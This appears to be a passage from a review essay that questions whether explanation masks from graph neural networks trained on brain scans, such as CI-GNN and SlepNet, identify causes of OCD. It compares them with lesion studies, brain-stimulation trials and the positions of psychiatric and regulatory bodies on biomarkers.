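Some networks are meant to find causes directly. *CI-GNN* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2023) describes a graph network that looks for connections "causally related" to the diagnosis. The network is based on Granger causality, an idea from economics. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other's future. Granger causality is defined by prediction, but the time order gives it some bearing on causes, because effects don't come before their causes.

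CI-GNN keeps the prediction and drops the time order. Each person has one brain graph and one diagnosis, and patients in these datasets usually had their diagnosis before the scan. The network works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the graph into two sets of numbers, α (56 per region) and β (8 per region), from which a decoder tries to rebuild the graph.
2. Training makes α informative about the diagnosis Y and keeps α and β independent, by maximising I(α; Y | β) − I(α; β).
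3. A second decoder turns α into a smaller graph, σ(ααᵀ), and a classifier predicts the diagnosis from it.

The first term in step 2 is the conditional mutual information,

I(α; Y | β) = H(Y | β) − H(Y | α, β),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the amount by which α reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis for someone who already knows β. The second term, I(α; β), is the information that α and β share.

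Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a cause of OCD from a consequence of it. For example, if a study has equal numbers of patients and controls, and a region is abnormal in 60% of patients and 30% of controls, knowing the state of the region lowers the uncertainty about the diagnosis from 1 bit to 0.933. Knowing the diagnosis lowers the uncertainty about the region from 0.993 bits to 0.926. Both reductions are 0.067 bits. The objective also favours anything that helps predict the diagnosis, so if patients move more in the scanner, it favours putting the effects of movement into α, the supposedly causal part.

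Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model an intervention. They cite O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who showed that conditional mutual information can equal the effect of an intervention. But the equality depends on the causal diagram being correct, and here the diagram already includes an arrow from α to Y, meaning that α causes Y. That is a safe assumption when Y is a model's own output, because the computer calculates the output from the input, but researchers don't yet know whether it holds when Y is a psychiatric diagnosis, and that is what they want to find out.

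*CI-GNN* does not distinguish causes of the "decision" from causes of the "label". The classifier takes the small graph as input, so that graph influences the model's decisions. However, the quantity maximised in training uses the true diagnoses, not the model's predictions. It measures an association between learned features and diagnoses and does not estimate what causes the disorder.

(The proof in the appendix has a further problem. It compares predictions from α alone with predictions from α and β together, which measures what β adds. This is probably a slip, since the training objective has the letters the right way round, and the corrected proof would still be about prediction.)

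On the artificial house-or-ring task, CI-GNN's explanations had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the next best method. The dataset's designers assigned labels by shape, so the shape does determine the label. The background has the same tree-like form in both classes and carries no information about the label. The test therefore shows that CI-GNN can separate informative connections from uninformative ones. A test of causal claims would have to include a feature that the label itself produces and check that the method leaves it out.

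On real scans, Zheng and colleagues rely on comparison with the literature to judge explanations. When other explanation methods highlighted connections within the cerebellum in depression, they took this as a sign of spurious correlation, calling it incompatible with "common sense" because the cerebellum controls movement. However, *Distance-Aware Joint Spatio-Temporal Graph Contrastive Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Diagnosis* cites prior evidence of cerebellar abnormalities in depression. In autism, CI-GNN highlighted connections between the cerebellum and the visual network that no earlier study had reported. Zheng and colleagues called this a "novel discovery", though they added that it needs further investigation.

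CI-GNN became less accurate without its causal term. That is a good reason to keep the term in a classifier, but it doesn't show that the regions the model highlights cause the illness, because a consequence of the illness can also be an excellent predictor.

### Evidence about causes in OCD

To choose between the five stories, researchers have to follow people over time or observe what happens when something changes the brain.

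**Scans before onset.** A brain difference that is present before any symptoms cannot be a consequence of them or of treatment, though the difference and the disorder could still share a cause. Studies that scan people before onset have to be large, because few participants will develop the disorder. *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Lauro, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), a review of brain stimulation and surgery, reports that OCD affects 2–3% of people in the United States. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows American children as they grow up, began by scanning 11,604 of them. If 2–3% eventually develop OCD, that would be roughly 230 to 350 children.

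Such data are not enough if a study uses only one time point. Bae, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning brain dynamics across distinct scaling regimes reveals psychiatric signatures*, trained an attention-based network on ABCD scans from the first year only. For ADHD, they therefore compared children who already had high symptom scores with children who did not.

A stroke or tumour that comes before the first symptoms is hard to explain as an effect of OCD. *From Lesions to Networks*, a conference abstract by Cotovio, Descalço and colleagues (2026), covers 123 published cases of OCD after brain damage. The researchers could trace the lesion on images in 40 of them. Compared with 608 other lesions, these lay mostly in the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal poles. The researchers then used resting scans of 1,000 other people to find regions whose activity normally fluctuates with that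 of the damaged sites. The sites were consistently connected to the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and to the basal ganglia, the deep structures that include the striatum.

This is much closer to evidence of mechanism than any mask, and it favours the classical circuit that was missing from SlepNet's list of regions. The temporal poles could count as a partial match for SlepNet's left temporal area. The main weakness is selection, because doctors publish case reports about unusual patients, and we cannot tell from these cases how many people with the same damage never develop OCD. It can also be unclear whether the lesion or the symptoms came first. For example, *Obsessive-compulsive symptoms in two patients with strategic basal ganglia lesions* describes a 26-year-old woman with a basal ganglia lesion who had had obsessions and compulsions since childhood.

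**Surgery and stimulation.** Surgeons have treated severe OCD by destroying small amounts of tissue, and more recently by implanting electrodes, a method called deep brain stimulation. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses magnetic pulses from outside the head and reaches only a few centimetres deep. Lauro and colleagues report these results, in which a response usually means that the symptom score fell by at least 35%:

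| Target | Method | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cingulum, a fibre bundle | Surgical lesion | 64 | 47% responded fully and 22% partially |
| Ventral capsule and ventral striatum | Deep brain stimulation | 26 | 61.5% responded |
| Subthalamic nucleus | Deep brain stimulation | 16 | 75% responded, 38% with sham stimulation (a fall of more than 25%) |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex | Deep TMS | 99 | 38.1% responded, 11.1% with sham stimulation |

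The sham results are a reason for caution about the first two rows, because those studies had no sham group. Still, the sham-controlled trials show that changing activity at these sites can reduce symptoms, which no analysis of resting scans could establish.

None of these targets came from a GNN. Doctors first tried deep brain stimulation for OCD in 1999 because surgical lesions had helped. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (Karas, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how the target shifted over the years in response to surgical results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed stimulation of the ventral capsule in 2009, under an exemption that does not require the usual proof of effectiveness, and cleared deep TMS for OCD in 2018.

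The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the best match between SlepNet's mask and the literature, is also a TMS target. Lauro and colleagues support it with a meta-analysis of 21 randomised trials, in which symptoms improved by 0.50 standard deviations more with real stimulation than with sham. This doesn't establish a link between the mask and the disease mechanism, because the same region is the most common TMS target for depression. Stimulation meant to strengthen activity on the left and stimulation meant to weaken it on the right also both seem to help. In a trial with 61 patients, stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and stimulating an area involved in planning movements led to similar improvement. *Optimizing non-invasive brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder* mentions a low-frequency protocol for the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and a movement area that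 did no better than sham.

Stimulation can help without correcting the original fault. If the prefrontal cortex is compensating for a problem in the striatum, improving its function would relieve symptoms. Stimulation can also affect areas beyond its target. *Metaanalysis of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (rTMS) Efficacy for OCD Treatment* found that the three effective protocols, aimed at different places, all produced strong electric fields in the same two circuits. *Therapeutic DBS for OCD Suppresses the Default Mode Network* reports that stimulation through electrodes deep in the brain affected a whole network. The illness may therefore originate somewhere other than the region where stimulation works.

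More convincing evidence comes from recording the brain while changing it. *Invasive brain mapping identifies personalized therapeutic neuromodulation targets* describes a patient whose doctors implanted electrodes across the classical OCD circuit and tested many sites over several days. Stimulating two sites in the right ventral capsule quickly reduced the patient's symptoms. Longer stimulation there also suppressed activity in the orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex, where activity had tracked symptom severity. This is only one case, but stimulation changed both brain activity and symptoms as the circuit model predicts.

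Even here the direction of the effect is puzzling. Damage connected with the orbitofrontal cortex can lead to OCD, yet in this patient suppressing orbitofrontal activity coincided with relief. Perhaps damage leaves the rest of the circuit overactive. Knowing that a region takes part in a disorder doesn't tell us whether a treatment should raise or lower its activity, and SlepNet's mask has no positive or negative signs that could help.

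Drug trials can test whether changing a biological process changes the illness, but they are poor at locating a mechanism because drugs reach the whole brain. Researchers could scan patients repeatedly during a randomised trial. If the drug changed the prefrontal cortex first and symptoms improved later, mostly in the patients whose scans had changed, this would support a mechanism. If all the trial showed was that the prefrontal cortex and symptoms both changed more than with placebo, the two changes could be separate effects of the drug.

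### From a mask to a trial

Neither Viswanath and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested a highlighted region by stimulating it or by following people who had not yet become ill. A fair test would randomly assign patients to stimulation of the highlighted region, stimulation of another region that is equally easy to reach, or sham stimulation. The second group is essential because stimulation seems to help in OCD at many different targets.

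The trial would be expensive. If 45% of patients responded to stimulation of the highlighted region and 30% to stimulation of the other, researchers would need about 160 people in each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 25 to 30 sessions per person, the two groups would need at least 8,000 sessions, not counting the sham group.

The best argument for masks is that a SlepNet training run takes only about an hour on one graphics processor, so a mask can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 regions would make good targets, and a mask is four times as likely to highlight a good target as a poor one. Choosing a highlighted region would raise the chance of a good target from 5% to 17%. Five out of six such trials would still fail, but that is a real improvement for an hour of computing. However, a direct comparison of patients and controls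 takes just as little computing, so the mask has to beat that comparison, not just a random choice.

Masks can also be useful when they have no connection to a disease mechanism. Rahman and colleagues list debugging and validating models among the main purposes of explanations. If a mask highlights a ventricle, developers know to look for an artefact. The mask only has to be faithful to the model for this purpose.

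The harm from a poor target depends on the treatment. With TMS, a patient might lose six weeks. Surgery is far riskier, and small differences in location matter a great deal. Lauro and colleagues report that in an early series of 25 patients whose surgeons cut fibres in the internal capsule, half developed apathy and problems with planning and self-control. After surgeons moved the lesion lower, only 1 of 55 patients became apathetic. Masks did not cause these harms, but the harms show why nobody should choose a surgical target from a map of the regions that helped a classifier make its predictions.

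### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Premature claims about biomarkers are easy to find. Bae and colleagues write that their network "delivers interpretable biomarkers". In the ABCD data, its AUC was 0.556 for depression and 0.645 for ADHD, which correspond to accuracies of about 54% and 60% under the conversion used for the OCD classifiers. The improvement of up to 41% reported in the abstract is over the worst competing method on autism, in a sample of 141 people. The improvement over the best competing method was 16%, which Bae and colleagues do not mark as statistically significant.

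They also write that the clinical results revealed the network's "therapeutic potential", and give as an example a 0.92% improvement in predicting depression scores. This too is a comparison with the worst competitor. The best competitor did better than their network, and in any case predicting a score does not treat anybody. (In fairness, they did check for confounds. When they matched participants on age, sex, head motion and site, performance did not fall.)

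More careful wording would usually cost only a few extra words:

| Study | Published wording | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanath and colleagues | "neural substrates of the psychiatric condition" | Regions with high mask values in a network that classified scans of 23 people with OCD and 28 controls |
| Zheng and colleagues | "causal biomarkers" | Connections that the network built from features associated with the diagnosis |
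| Bae and colleagues | "interpretable biomarkers" | Attention patterns that differed on average between people with and without the diagnosis |
| Cotovio and colleagues | "causal evidence for the brain circuits underlying OCD" | Damage to sites connected with these circuits can lead to OCD in some people |

The last row needs the least correction, because lesions do bear on causes.

Loose wording could mislead clinicians. A mask shared by everyone, like SlepNet's, would be the same whether a prediction was right or wrong, so it could not help a doctor decide whether to believe a particular prediction. But a doctor who sees a picture of the brain next to a prediction may think it shows something found in that patient.

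A brain picture can also make a diagnosis look more solid than it is. Bae and colleagues classified children as having ADHD if they scored above 65 on a behaviour checklist. The resulting "signature" depends on that cut-off, and training the same network with a cut-off of 60 could produce a different one. A mask shows that scans contain some information about a label, but it doesn't show that the label corresponds to a single disease. This matters because the diagnostic categories are themselves in dispute. *Transdiagnostic Biomarkers of Psychopathology* gives the variety within diagnoses and the overlap between them as one reason why clinically useful biomarkers "remain limited". *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes*, a 2026 commentary in Psychiatric Times, argues that the planned revision of the DSM, the main American diagnostic manual, largely overlooks whether its diagnoses are valid.

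### Professional and regulatory positions

The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM, wants to include biology in it. A future edition could have four parts, one of them for biomarkers and other biological factors (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). In *The Future of DSM* (2026), the subcommittee responsible (Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues) reviewed candidates from genetics, brain imaging, blood tests and wearable devices, and proposed a process for adding them as evidence accumulates. The association is not endorsing current scans. Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* describes the candidates, including patterns of brain activity, as "not validated for routine use".

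The American College of Neuropsychopharmacology takes a similar view in its position paper *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the FDA and the National Institute of Mental Health. They write that few psychiatric biomarkers have "progressed beyond exploratory use". Some, such as the stress hormone cortisol in depression, looked promising in early studies but gave inconsistent results in treatment trials. Khalsa and colleagues also warn that AI-based methods risk overfitting, and call prospective validation essential.

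They take Alzheimer's disease as the example to follow. The FDA's labels for the drugs lecanemab and donanemab instruct doctors to confirm that a patient has amyloid, the protein the drugs remove, before starting treatment. The marker is useful because it identifies people who have the drugs' target.

Khalsa and colleagues describe three ways regulators come to accept a biomarker: scientific consensus based on published studies, validation during the development of a particular drug, and a formal qualification programme. Each biomarker also needs a context of use, which states exactly what it is for. For an OCD mask, this could be "selecting patients for a trial of prefrontal stimulation". Researchers would then have to show that patients with the highlighted pattern respond better to that stimulation than patients without it. A shared mask could not be used this way.
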